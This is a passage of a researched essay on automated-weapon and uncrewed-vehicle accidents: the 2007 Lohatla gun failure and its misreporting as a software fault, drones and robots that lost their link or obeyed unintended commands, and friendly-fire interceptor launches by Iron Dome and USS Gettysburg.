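The best-known detail of the accident, that a woman officer risked her life trying to shut down the gun, comes from the newspaper report by Hosken and colleagues. In their version, the gun jammed and the officer went forward to help the gunner clear it. Another shell then exploded accidentally and set off some of the ammunition in the magazines. The gun began to fire wildly and swing through a full circle. The officer tried to shut it off but could not, because "the computer gremlin had taken over".

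The reporters did not name the officer or anyone who had seen her, and did not know whether she had survived. They introduced the jam and what followed with "it is believed". Sapa repeated the story the same day in Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), but credited it to the Saturday Star, a Johannesburg newspaper, so the Sapa report was not a second source. The explosion had somewhat better support, because the defence force's spokesman, Brigadier General Kwena Mangope, told reporters that there appeared to have been "some sort of explosion" after the jam. But he also said he was assuming a mechanical problem, and Lekota did not mention an explosion in his speech four days later.

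Lekota did not mention the officer either. He named the safety officer, a Captain Mpele, but did not describe anyone trying to stop the gun. Press reports of the board's findings do not describe such an attempt either. The board may have heard testimony about one and left it out of a short briefing, so the omission does not prove that the story is false. Still, a minister paying tribute to the dead and injured had good reason to mention an act of courage if he believed it had happened.

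The story that an officer tried to stop the gun and found a computer overriding her also depends on the long burst. If the gun had emptied its magazines, an officer beside it would have had at least 15 seconds to reach a control and find that it did not work. In two seconds, someone already at the gun could have begun to reach for a switch but hardly more, and could not have discovered that a computer was overriding her. The computer was also not supposed to control the gun in manual mode.

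Technicians had to repair the gun just before it swung. The story about the officer might be a garbled account of that repair, or an officer might have reached for the controls too late to stop the gun. According to Lekota, all the dead and injured came from the guns to the left. If so, an officer at the right-hand gun would probably have been unhurt and could have told the board what she did.

### The board of inquiry

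Two days after the accident, the army set up a board of inquiry under Johan Jooste, a retired major general. The board had to establish the cause, any civil or criminal liability, and how to prevent another accident. A technical committee of independent engineers and scientists examined the failure. *Accident investigation* (Kirsten, 2008), a conference poster from the CSIR, South Africa's state research council, later presented the technical investigation as a case study.

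The army stopped firing its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns while the board worked. A defence reply in Parliament, published by the monitoring site People's Assembly, stated that the halt would last until the cause was known. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported that the soldiers' trade union, Sandu, wanted all similar weapons withdrawn until independent experts had certified them. The union blamed the guns' age and maintenance, and cited a police ballistics report that had found a mechanical malfunction. The police had found no sign of negligence.

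Lekota announced the board's findings on 25 January 2008. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the failure happened on gun 124, where the link between the hand-motor selector lever and the traverse gearbox broke. The traverse gearbox turns the gun from side to side, and the lever, judging by its name, selects whether a person or a motor turns it. If the link breaks, the lever can be in one position while the gearbox is in another, or in neither. A crew looking at the lever would then believe they had made the gun safe.

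The weak part was a pin. Inspectors checked the army's 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. If those ten were spread evenly, then

expected number in a row of eight guns = 8 × 10 ÷ 48 ≈ 1.7

so a typical firing line would have included one or two guns with a sheared pin. Yet only one gun is known to have turned on its neighbours in an exercise. A gun with a sheared pin could apparently go on firing normally, perhaps for years, which helps explain how the fault spread through a fifth of the guns without anyone dealing with it. It also means that hundreds of successful rounds two days earlier were weak evidence that a gun was safe.

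How anyone could have stopped the gun from turning depends on what turned it, which reports of the findings do not state. If the motor turned it, cutting the power might have worked, given enough time. But if the broken link left the mount free to turn, the recoil of one barrel could have pushed it round, because each barrel sits to one side of the centre. In that case, cutting the power would have stopped the swing only if it also stopped the firing.

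The board found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about the failure, how to correct the problem, or what maintenance the pins needed. Nobody at the briefing knew whether the earlier failure had killed anyone. If the finding is right, a written warning could have prevented the accident. Similarly, Patriot crews in Jordan saw false missile tracks in 2003, but nobody reported them to the batteries in Kuwait.

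The board recommended that the army inspect and maintain the guns before using them, even for training, and that it train without live ammunition. It also recommended redesigning the guns for safer handling and testing them again before the army accepted them back. A redesign went further than replacing ten pins, which suggests that the board was unwilling to rely on inspections to keep a broken pin from releasing a gun.

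### Whose fault was the pin?

Lekota would not name the manufacturer, although the press had identified the gun as an Oerlikon the day after the accident. He had not decided whether to take action against the company and did not know whether it accepted responsibility. The company is not known to have replied publicly to the board's accusation. In October, before the board made the accusation, ITWeb had asked the company's South African agent, Intertechnic, for comment and had not received a response.

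The public therefore has only one side of the argument, and it comes from an organisation that would otherwise have had to explain why nobody had noticed ten broken pins. Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* reports that South Africa bought the guns in 1963 as Mark I models and upgraded 48 of them to Mark V in 1990. The country was then under an arms embargo, and it is unclear whether Oerlikon took part in the upgrade. If others did the work without it, the company could have argued that it had no duty to support the upgraded guns.

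After the dispute, Intertechnic won a contract worth $446,898 that covered support for the guns, according to Army Technology. The publication describes the fault as a design flaw. In 2014 the army chose the German group Rheinmetall, which had absorbed Oerlikon's air-defence business, to modernise its air-defence artillery.

The police passed their file to the provincial director of public prosecutions. Engelbrecht expected a formal inquest, which in South Africa is a public hearing into whether anyone is to blame for a death. There is no known record of one. An inquest could have questioned the technicians, the safety officer and perhaps the company under oath, and might have settled how long the burst lasted and whether the story of the officer was true.

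### Would end-stops have held the gun?

The main critic of the official explanation was Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran the defence company CCII and had worked on two upgrade programmes for South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s. Four days after the accident, he told ITWeb that he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials in the mid-1990s. The testers put a steel pole on each side of the gun with a rope between the poles, and the gun eventually knocked them down.

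Young suspected the software. He had heard that Oerlikon warned against fully automatic control of this gun, and that engineers in South Africa had automated it anyway, without the company's help. He also asked the simpler question of whether anyone had set arcs of fire for the guns and enforced them with end-stops.

After the board blamed a mechanical failure, Young kept pressing the question and still alleged negligence. He told Engelbrecht that, according to the information he had, the end-stops were not in place. He said they would have kept the gun from swinging out of its arc and would have cut off the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. He considered fitting them standard safety procedure.

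Young was not at Lohatla and did not identify his source, but his claim fits what happened. Lekota mentioned clamps and software boundaries in his speech, but no end-stops. The stronger evidence is that the gun turned far enough to fire along the row, which properly set end-stops would have prevented if they had held. Either nobody fitted them, or somebody set them too wide, or they broke. The rope and poles show that breakage is possible, because a mount weighing several tons can smash through a light barrier. A proper end-stop would have to be much stronger, or cut the power before the gun reached it.

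End-stops would not have interfered with the exercise. The targets were at least 1,500 metres straight ahead, and the nearest crew were at 90 degrees to the line of fire. Even to hit a target in front of any other gun in the row, a gun would have had to turn at most about 5 degrees. Stops at 30 degrees on either side would have left ample room to aim and kept a runaway burst well in front of the other crews. They could be fitted only for training, since permanent stops at that angle would make the gun nearly useless in war, when it has to turn in every direction to follow aircraft.

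The people in danger at Lohatla stayed in known positions, unlike the ships around a Phalanx, so an interlock could have protected them whether the cause was a sheared pin, a loose clamp or a software fault. The army could also have protected the crews by putting the guns farther apart or staggering them, because one burst would then have been unlikely to reach all seven crews.

The board's finding is compatible with Young's criticism, because the board explained why the gun came loose, while Young asked why nothing then stopped it. The verdict of "mechanical error" and "not human negligence" resolves Young's criticism only if the board considered end-stops and found good reason not to have them. Press reports of the board's findings contain no such reason.

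### How the accident became a software failure

The idea that a computer killed the soldiers began with the "gremlin" in the first newspaper report and gained technical detail from Young's interview with ITWeb. It changed as it spread abroad. ITWeb had reported Young's general point that South Africa had added automation to guns not designed for it. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) turned this into a claim that the gun had been under fully automatic control during the accident, although Lekota had told Parliament the opposite two days earlier.

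On the same day, *When Software Bugs Kill* (Rich, 2007), a post on a computer-security blog, presented the software bug as a fact in its headline. Time magazine's technology blog wrote of "robotic cannons" that could find targets and reload themselves. This fairly describes what the gun can do in its automated mode, but not what it was doing that morning. Both posts took their information from a blog at the American technology magazine Wired, so their agreement did not make the story more likely to be true.

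The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies*, which also drew on Wired, combined the conflicting accounts. It reported that the guns were on manual, as Lekota had said, but repeated the story of the officer. It also said the gun fired for an eighth of a second before running out of ammunition. The short burst came from Sapa's report of Lekota's speech, while the claim that the gun ran out of ammunition came from the newspaper report that the speech had contradicted.

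Some people doubted the software theory from the start. Jim O'Halloran, of the reference work *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence*, told New Scientist that a simple mechanical failure was more likely. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* quoted him as saying that "it is not a robot gone out of control". He was right about that, but he thought a jammed shell had set off the ammunition and sent the gun spinning, and the board found a different cause. MountainRunner's *Automation not a factor in ‘Robotic rampage’?* (2007) used his comments to argue that the mere presence of automation can change the debate over an accident. By early November, Engelbrecht (2007) wrote in *Software causes missile delay* that most observers had discounted a software fault.

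The correction did not spread as widely as the original story. Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) called the gun robotic a week after Lekota's speech. More than seventeen years after the board reported, Oyewole, Isike and colleagues opened their journal article *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (2025) by describing Lohatla as a landmark in understanding automated weapons on the continent. They wrote that people believed the cause was a software error, though it might have been mechanical, and cited only reports from 2007. They argued that the accident showed a danger of automated weapons "regardless of the cause", because such a weapon can kill even the people meant to control it.

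That danger is real, but at Lohatla it came from a loose traverse, not from automation. An older twin-barrelled gun with no computer could have done the same if it had this fault. Better software or a manual override would not have helped, because the crews had already chosen manual mode. A faster emergency switch would have had to work within about two seconds. A sound pin or a strong end-stop would probably have saved all nine soldiers.

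## Uncrewed vehicles that stopped obeying, 1999 to 2025

The soldiers killed at Lohatla were within metres of the gun that shot them, but the operator of an uncrewed vehicle may be on another continent and can stop it only by radio. If the radio fails, the vehicle follows instructions it was given in advance. Between 1999 and 2025 these instructions sometimes failed, and some vehicles caused accidents by stopping or by carrying out an unintended command.

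### What a vehicle does on a lost link

An operator sends commands to a nearby drone directly, and to a distant one through a satellite. Short interruptions are common, for example when the aircraft banks and its own body blocks the antenna. The on-board computer therefore treats the link as lost only when the time since the last valid signal passes a set limit. It then starts a program that the crew loaded earlier.

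A large drone that loses contact with its crew typically flies to a chosen point and circles there while they try to reconnect. If they can't, it follows a planned route home, and some types can land by themselves. A ground robot usually stops, and a boat idles its engine.

The right time limit depends on the vehicle and its surroundings:

distance covered before the program starts = speed × time limit

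If the limit is 30 seconds, to use invented figures, an aircraft flying at 80 metres a second covers 2.4 kilometres, which is harmless in an empty sky. A robot driving at 2 metres a second covers 60 metres, far enough to cross a road and hit someone. The robot needs a much shorter limit, but it will then stop for many interruptions that would have ended by themselves.

A radio off switch doesn't work when the link is lost, because the stop command travels over that link. A second receiver used only for stopping helps if it doesn't share a weak point with the first. The Snark missile's destruct system had such a weak point because it shared the missile's electrical supply.

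Designers can also have the control station continuously transmit permission to run, and make the vehicle stop when it loses that signal. This keeps the vehicle from running on after a radio failure, but every radio failure then stops it, even if nothing else is wrong, and an enemy can stop it by jamming the signal.

| Vehicle | Usual response to a lost link | Danger if it stops | Danger if it carries on |
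|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | Halts | The enemy captures it, or it slides down a slope | It drives into people |
| Boat | Idles | It drifts, and other vessels hit it | It hits something or leaves the area |
| Aircraft | Circles, returns or lands | It crashes | It crosses a border or enters busy airspace |

### The Global Hawk that obeyed the wrong people, 1999

On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone then in development, was on a test flight over the California desert. The pilot of an F-16 following the drone saw it roll onto its back at 400 miles an hour and dive into the ground. Thompson writes in *The Pentagon Capers* that the drone had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral.

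A team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada had sent the Global Hawk a flight-termination command, which deliberately ends a flight. The team was testing the command for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month and did not know that a Global Hawk was in the air. *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the programme, concludes that the drone "responded exactly as designed". The crash injured nobody but destroyed a $45 million aircraft and the programme's only complete set of sensors.

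The Nellis transmitter could reach the drone because the drone flew so high. Norris, an aviation journalist, reported that the signal came from more than 250 kilometres away. Over flat ground, a transmitter reaches an aircraft out to roughly

distance in kilometres = 4.1 × √(aircraft's height in metres)

The radio horizon for an aircraft at 3,000 metres is about 225 kilometres, so an aircraft at that height would have been out of range. At 15,000 metres, a height suited to a Global Hawk, the horizon is about 500 kilometres. The Air Force had made its rules for lower aircraft. Flight International (2000) reported that the rules required test ranges to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, and that Nellis and the drone's home range at Edwards Air Force Base were in separate areas.

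NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the drone received both parts of the command, "arm" and "destruct", from a range that was not involved in its flight. Requiring two steps protects against a burst of interference or one wrongly pressed button, but it did not help here because the people at Nellis were deliberately testing the sequence and believed that no aircraft would receive it.

Once the drone had received the sequence, nobody could cancel it. RAND notes that no person on board or on the ground could disregard the command. A short delay during which the drone's own operators could veto the command might have saved the drone. But that delay would be dangerous if the drone were heading for a town, and if the operators had lost their link, their veto would not reach it.

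Some of the causes were mundane. Ryan, the maker, had aborted the flight three days earlier and tried again on a Monday. The accident report found that Ryan had not followed the notification procedures for the new date. Some participants told RAND that the company had informed the right office, but that the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave.

### Can a code prevent a mistaken stop?

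The Air Force changed its frequency procedures and modified the Global Hawk's termination arrangements. But in November 2001, another stop command destroyed a working vehicle, a Strategic Target System missile launched from Kodiak, Alaska. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), an "inadvertent destruct action" ended the flight about 55 seconds after launch, while the range was transferring control of the destruct receiver from a ground transmitter to an aircraft. The missile had been on course and within all its safety limits.

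The two losses led to work on an encrypted system. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) describes a demonstration in which testers used it to end the flight of an air-to-air missile. Encryption blocks stray signals and commands from unauthorized senders. The Nellis team had good reason to hold a valid key, so encryption would have saved the Global Hawk only if each range or each aircraft had its own. It might not have helped at Kodiak, because that destruct action occurred while the missile's own range was handing over control.

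Adding transmitters and authorizing more people to use them makes a needed stop command more likely to get through, but it also increases the chance that someone sends one by accident.

An ordinary control signal meant for one drone can disable another. On 24 September 2020, a Reaper, a large armed drone, was slowing down after landing at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency. The first lost its uplink, turned left off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. As in the Global Hawk crash 21 years earlier, the two crews did not know they were using the same frequency, but this time they were at the same airfield.

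### The armed robots in Iraq, 2007

In the summer of 2007 the U.S. Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. A soldier drove each small tracked vehicle and fired its machine gun by remote control. The robots did not choose targets, and the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that they fired only when the operator pressed a button.

The following April, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had swivelled and apparently tried to aim at American soldiers. The story came, via Popular Mechanics, from a conference talk by Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems. Fahey's own account was much milder. He said, "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move." Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, reported from the same conference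 that the turret had moved without a command but that no gun had ever fired by itself. Fahey added that "everybody lost confidence in it".

Popular Mechanics also wrote that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq almost at once. Fahey denied this in an email to Danger Room, a defence blog at Wired. The blog's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) also quoted a spokeswoman for the maker, Foster-Miller, who called the whole story "an urban legend". But she acknowledged that the robot had moved without a command three times, all before its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one of these movements and a broken solder joint another, and the company added duplicate wiring and double soldering in response.

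The remaining uncommanded movement happened when testers left a robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. When its motor began to overheat, the robot switched the motor off to protect it and slid down the hill.

Fahey, as quoted, didn't say when or where the gun moved, so his account doesn't contradict the spokeswoman's, though she had an obvious interest in saying that every fault occurred before certification. In another version, the chassis moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment. None of these versions supports the claim that a robot aimed at anyone.

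The design also made that claim unlikely. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) lists a gun mount that could turn only 30 degrees to either side. A fault in the mount could not have turned the gun on soldiers behind it, though the whole vehicle could still have turned.

Dean, who managed the project at Foster-Miller, and Zecca, who managed it for the Army, described three changes that the Army had requested. Engineers disabled firing on the move because the mount was not stabilised. They changed the firing command so that the operator had to follow a set sequence and could see when communications were poor. They also added a kill switch that could power down the robot from farther away than soldiers would use it in combat. The extra range was sensible for a radio switch, since operators are most likely to need it when the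 robot has driven out of normal control range.

An account quoted by the blogger jjwiseman (2007) explains why the Army worried about communications. Weak signals had sometimes delayed orders by as much as eight seconds. The robot's top speed was 7 feet a second, so

distance covered while a stop command is late = 7 × 8 = 56 feet, or about 17 metres

A late command to fire could be dangerous, because a civilian might have walked in front of the gun in the meantime, so the engineers made the robot ignore any command that did not arrive promptly. This rule works well for firing, but if they applied it to stopping, a robot with a poor signal would discard the operator's order to halt, even though a late halt is usually better than none.

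In Iraq, senior Army leaders did not trust the robots on patrol and kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. This kept the robots from driving off out of control, but the Army had bought them to be mobile. A Foster-Miller executive complained to Magnuson that a tripod would have done as well in those positions. The Army had authorised 80 more robots but never sought the money for them.

### Shooting down a Reaper, 2009

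SWORDS worked within a few hundred metres of its operator. In September 2009, controllers in the United States lost what the Air Force calls positive control of a Reaper flying a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood explains this term in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The Reaper was armed and heading towards Tajikistan.

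The controllers tried repeatedly to reconnect to the Reaper. When the drone stayed on a course out of Afghanistan, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, whose crew knocked out the drone's engine with a Sidewinder missile. The controllers regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which drew on a New York Times report about leaked military logs.

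The U.S. Air Force's statement at the time, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, puts the crash at about 5:30 a.m. on 13 September and mentions no civilian injuries or damage. It calls the missile shot "proactive measures" and gives no figure for how long the drone was out of control.

The Reaper's lost-link program should have kept it inside Afghanistan. Either the program malfunctioned, or someone had loaded a route that led out of the country. The Air Force did not publicly identify the cause at the time.

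Nobody could have counted on the link coming back, though it did, and waiting a few more minutes might have saved the drone. But if it had crossed the border, an American fighter would have had to follow it into another country's airspace or let it go. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls this the first time a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone, and cites a spokesman who said the order came only after the crew had exhausted every other option. In 2009 the Air Force had a guided missile and was firing over empty mountains, whereas two of its crews had tried to shoot down a drone in 1956 with unguided rockets and missed.

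### Drones that nobody caught

The Air Force could intercept the Reaper because it knew where the drone was. Four Predators, smaller armed drones, vanished over Afghanistan. The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* reports that each was carrying Hellfire missiles when its pilots lost the satellite link. The drones' transponders, which transmit an aircraft's identity and position, also stopped working. A complete electrical failure would explain why both the link and the transponders failed, and it would have disabled the lost-link program as well. If that happened, the drones probably crashed soon afterwards and did not need to be stopped.

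Another Predator disappeared on 4 September 2017. U.S. Air Force investigators attributed the disappearance to a lost link that the crew could not restore. The investigators never established why this happened, and nobody had found the wreckage when the inquiry ended.

On 20 August 2011, a controller in California lost every link to a Global Hawk over Afghanistan several hours into its mission and followed the correct procedures without success. The drone flew on but did not follow a plan home. Radar showed it still flying until ordinary turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*.

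These cases are a small part of the total. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), which reported the results of a Washington Post investigation, counts more than 400 large American military drones in major accidents since 2001. The causes also included mechanical breakdowns, bad weather and human error. In November 2025, a Reaper malfunctioned during an exercise off South Korea, and its operators could not save it after it lost contact with their ground station, according to Militarnyi's *Unknown UAV Crashes in Afghanistan, Likely MQ-9 Reaper* (2026).

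### A Fire Scout near Washington, 2010

On 2 August 2010, Navy operators in southern Maryland lost their link to a Fire Scout, a small uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight. It should have returned to its airfield, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-link program.

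At the Fire Scout's top speed of roughly 130 miles an hour, those 23 miles took at least ten minutes. The operators needed that time to realise that the helicopter was not turning back, work out that their own station might be the problem, and set up the other one. When a vehicle keeps going during a lost link, its crew has a chance to recover it, but in this case the helicopter was flying towards a capital city in the meantime.

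Changing control stations can also go wrong. A Global Hawk crashed in a field on 6 August 2021, after nearly 14 hours in the air. The trouble began when a workstation locked up. A pilot at the mission control station then failed to cut that station's link to the drone promptly. Investigators counted this failure among the causes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*.

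A crew that regains the data link can still crash the aircraft if they don't know what state it is in. In March 2016 a Predator crew lost their data link after a computer lock-up, worked through the checklist and regained control. Air Combat Command found that they then misunderstood how the flight controls were set, and the aircraft crashed. Hawley described the same difficulty among Patriot operators.

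### Drone boats, 2025

Tests off California in 2025 showed the limits of stopping as a safe response at sea. It seems much safer there than in the air, because a boat stays afloat without engine power.

In July the Navy was testing drone boats from several companies when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and riding up on a wave just before it hit. The moving boat then seems to have continued on its course.

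The first boat was stationary in the path of fast traffic. The second failed to avoid it, although it was visible, and didn't stop after hitting it. The people running the test knew the first boat had broken down, so they had time to halt the others or at least steer them away. A standing rule that every boat in the area stops when one does would have prevented this collision, but it would also have left a whole group of boats adrift.

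A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies when somebody accidentally sent a command that started the drone's engine. The drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. As with the Global Hawk, the vehicle carried out a command that nobody had intended for it at that moment. A towing crew has only seconds to react, too few to find out who is controlling the drone and call them. A switch on the hull that physically disconnects the engine would have worked without anyone having to react, because the crew could have turned it before attaching the line and no radio command could have undone it.

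In a trial in May, more than a dozen drone boats rejected commands and idled, as their designers had intended in cases of doubt. According to press reports that November, the drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews had to tow them back to shore. Each boat's response was safe on its own, but a shared software fault stopped many of them at once in the middle of an exercise, with too few people nearby to collect them quickly.

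### When stopping costs more than carrying on

A designer who has to choose between stopping and carrying on can compare the expected losses. Stopping is the better choice if

p × H > S

where p is the chance that the vehicle will do serious harm if it carries on, H is the cost of that harm, and S is the cost of stopping it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one lost link in 1,000 leads to a $200 million accident if the drone flies on, and that stopping means crashing a $15 million drone. Flying on then has an expected cost of $200,000 per lost link, and crashing the drone costs 75 times as much. A ground robot on a level road should stop at once when it loses its link, because stopping may cause only a few minutes' delay.

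The values change during an incident. p is low while an armed drone circles over a desert, but might rise to one half if the drone leaves the circle and flies towards a border. The expected cost of carrying on is then $100 million, so destroying the drone is clearly worthwhile. S can change too, because idling is almost harmless for a boat in empty water but very dangerous in front of another boat at full speed.

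This favours a response in stages. A drone would circle first, then return home, and end its own flight only if it left a permitted area. In 2009 a crewed fighter carried out the last stage. An on-board device could do it without a radio link, and American space launches already use such devices, although the technology had not spread to the other military services by late 2025. The device needs an accurate position for the drone, however. If it relies on satellite navigation, an enemy could bring down the aircraft by sending a false signal that makes it appear to have left the permitted area.

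## Interceptors fired in error, 2018 to 2026

In three incidents between 2018 and 2026, air defences fired more than one missile in error. The targets were machine-gun bullets from Gaza, two jets returning to an American aircraft carrier, and three American jets over Kuwait. A person seems to have approved the shots each time. The people involved could have declined to fire the first missile, or stopped before firing the next.

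### Iron Dome and the machine guns, March 2018

Iron Dome is an Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets. It predicts where a rocket will land and normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. Late on 25 March 2018, Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was holding a live-fire exercise. Iron Dome's radar misidentified some of the machine-gun fire as rockets heading towards Zikim, an Israeli community near the border, and batteries launched a series of interceptors.

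Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, the head of Israel's air defences, told reporters the next day, "There was system oversensitivity, and we had five seconds to decide." Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* also quotes him as denying any human or technical error. Ahronheim's *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (2018) reported that the army had raised the sensitivity on purpose because it expected demonstrations in Gaza in the following weeks.

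Haimovich did not say which mode the system was in. He said that the battery commander's decision to intercept was right, which suggests semi-automatic mode. *IDF official* (Guttman, 2018) quotes another senior officer as saying that "the system engages in response to a trajectory", which sounds more automatic. Both statements make sense if the computer proposed the shots because of the trajectory and the commander then authorised them.

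If so, the commander could have prevented the launch by doing nothing for five seconds, but he had no good reason to wait. The supposed rockets came from only five kilometres away, and Haimovich said he did not care at the time whether they were mortars, rockets or heavy machine-gun fire.

The low price of an interceptor, about $50,000, helps to explain this attitude. If a rocket landing among houses does $10 million of damage (an invented figure), it is worth the money to fire at anything with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being one, since 0.5 per cent of $10 million is $50,000. The army could then accept almost 200 false alarms for every real rocket. This calculation assumes that an error only wastes an interceptor, which is untrue wherever friendly aircraft are flying.

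The number of interceptors fired is uncertain. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, put it at about 20, and Ahronheim put it at 10. *Too Sensitive*, published by TWZ (formerly The War Zone), counted at least three salvos in residents' videos, of five, three and four missiles. If that count is right, at least 12 were fired and Ahronheim's figure is too low.

The Israeli accounts do not mention anyone halting the launches, so we cannot measure how long a stop took. The batteries may have stopped only because the radar no longer detected targets. The early salvos may also have looked successful. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* reproduces a post from that night in which Ahronheim reported that at least ten projectiles had come from Gaza and that Iron Dome had intercepted most of them. The army acknowledged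 forty minutes after the sirens that there had been no rockets.

An Iron Dome interceptor without a target can destroy itself, as a PAC-3 can. In November 2015, a battery at Ashkelon that had become more sensitive after an upgrade fired one missile at gunfire inside Gaza. The missile exploded in mid-air once it was clear there was nothing to hit, according to Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015).

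The interceptors fired in 2018 are not known to have injured anyone, though the sirens sent thousands of people to shelters. Reports that an Israeli tank had shelled two Hamas observation posts came about two hours after the alarm. The army did not have to decide on the shelling within five seconds, and by the time of the reports it had already announced that no rockets had been launched. Gross suggests that it may still have believed, wrongly, that Hamas had aimed the exercise at Israel.

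### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two American F/A-18F jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It destroyed one jet and narrowly missed the other. The Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier's group of ships, which was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was firing missiles and drones at ships.

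The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. The table follows Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), with radar detail from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Times are in universal time ("Zulu" in military usage), three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

| Time (Zulu) | What happened |
|---|---|
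| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches an attack on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence |
| Shortly before 11:25 p.m. | The Gettysburg restores full radar coverage, which it had reduced so that a helicopter could land |
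| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires at one jet, then at another; a legal officer notices friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The officer on watch for the strike group has still not ordered a halt |

People on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. They classified the two jets first as "unknown" and then as anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing.

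The jet they destroyed had been refuelling other aircraft. It was about 10 miles from the carrier, according to an unnamed source cited in The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*. The crew saw the missile climb and thought it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected about three seconds before it hit, and both survived.

### Broken equipment and human decisions

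USS Gettysburg had serious trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Its friend-or-foe equipment sometimes displayed old information or failed to show replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted code. The identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The Link 16 data link had been unreliable for weeks. The radar plane overhead might have provided a second check, but its radar also had problems.

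But firing the missiles was the captain's decision. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found this decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology.

Earlier decisions had left the captain badly informed. The carrier's air wing had circulated its air-defence plan to only some of the units involved. Nobody had properly reported the equipment faults up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know the friend-or-foe system was failing. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so the two had little practice working together.

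The radar coverage was deliberately reduced to protect the helicopter, but when a radar loses an aircraft and then finds it again, someone may have to re-identify it.

### Who objected

Navy investigators blamed the error partly on a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. The term means speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack alongside poor cohesion and too little joint training. Published accounts of the investigation do not describe anyone on the Gettysburg objecting aloud.

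However, according to Station HYPO's essay *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but somebody labelled the jet a missile when the radar found it again. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, wrote the essay in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed informants.

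Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions. He reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system and never reached the captain. Eyer thinks that saying it aloud might have averted the disaster. On the carrier, a woman announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or loudly enough for anyone to take notice.

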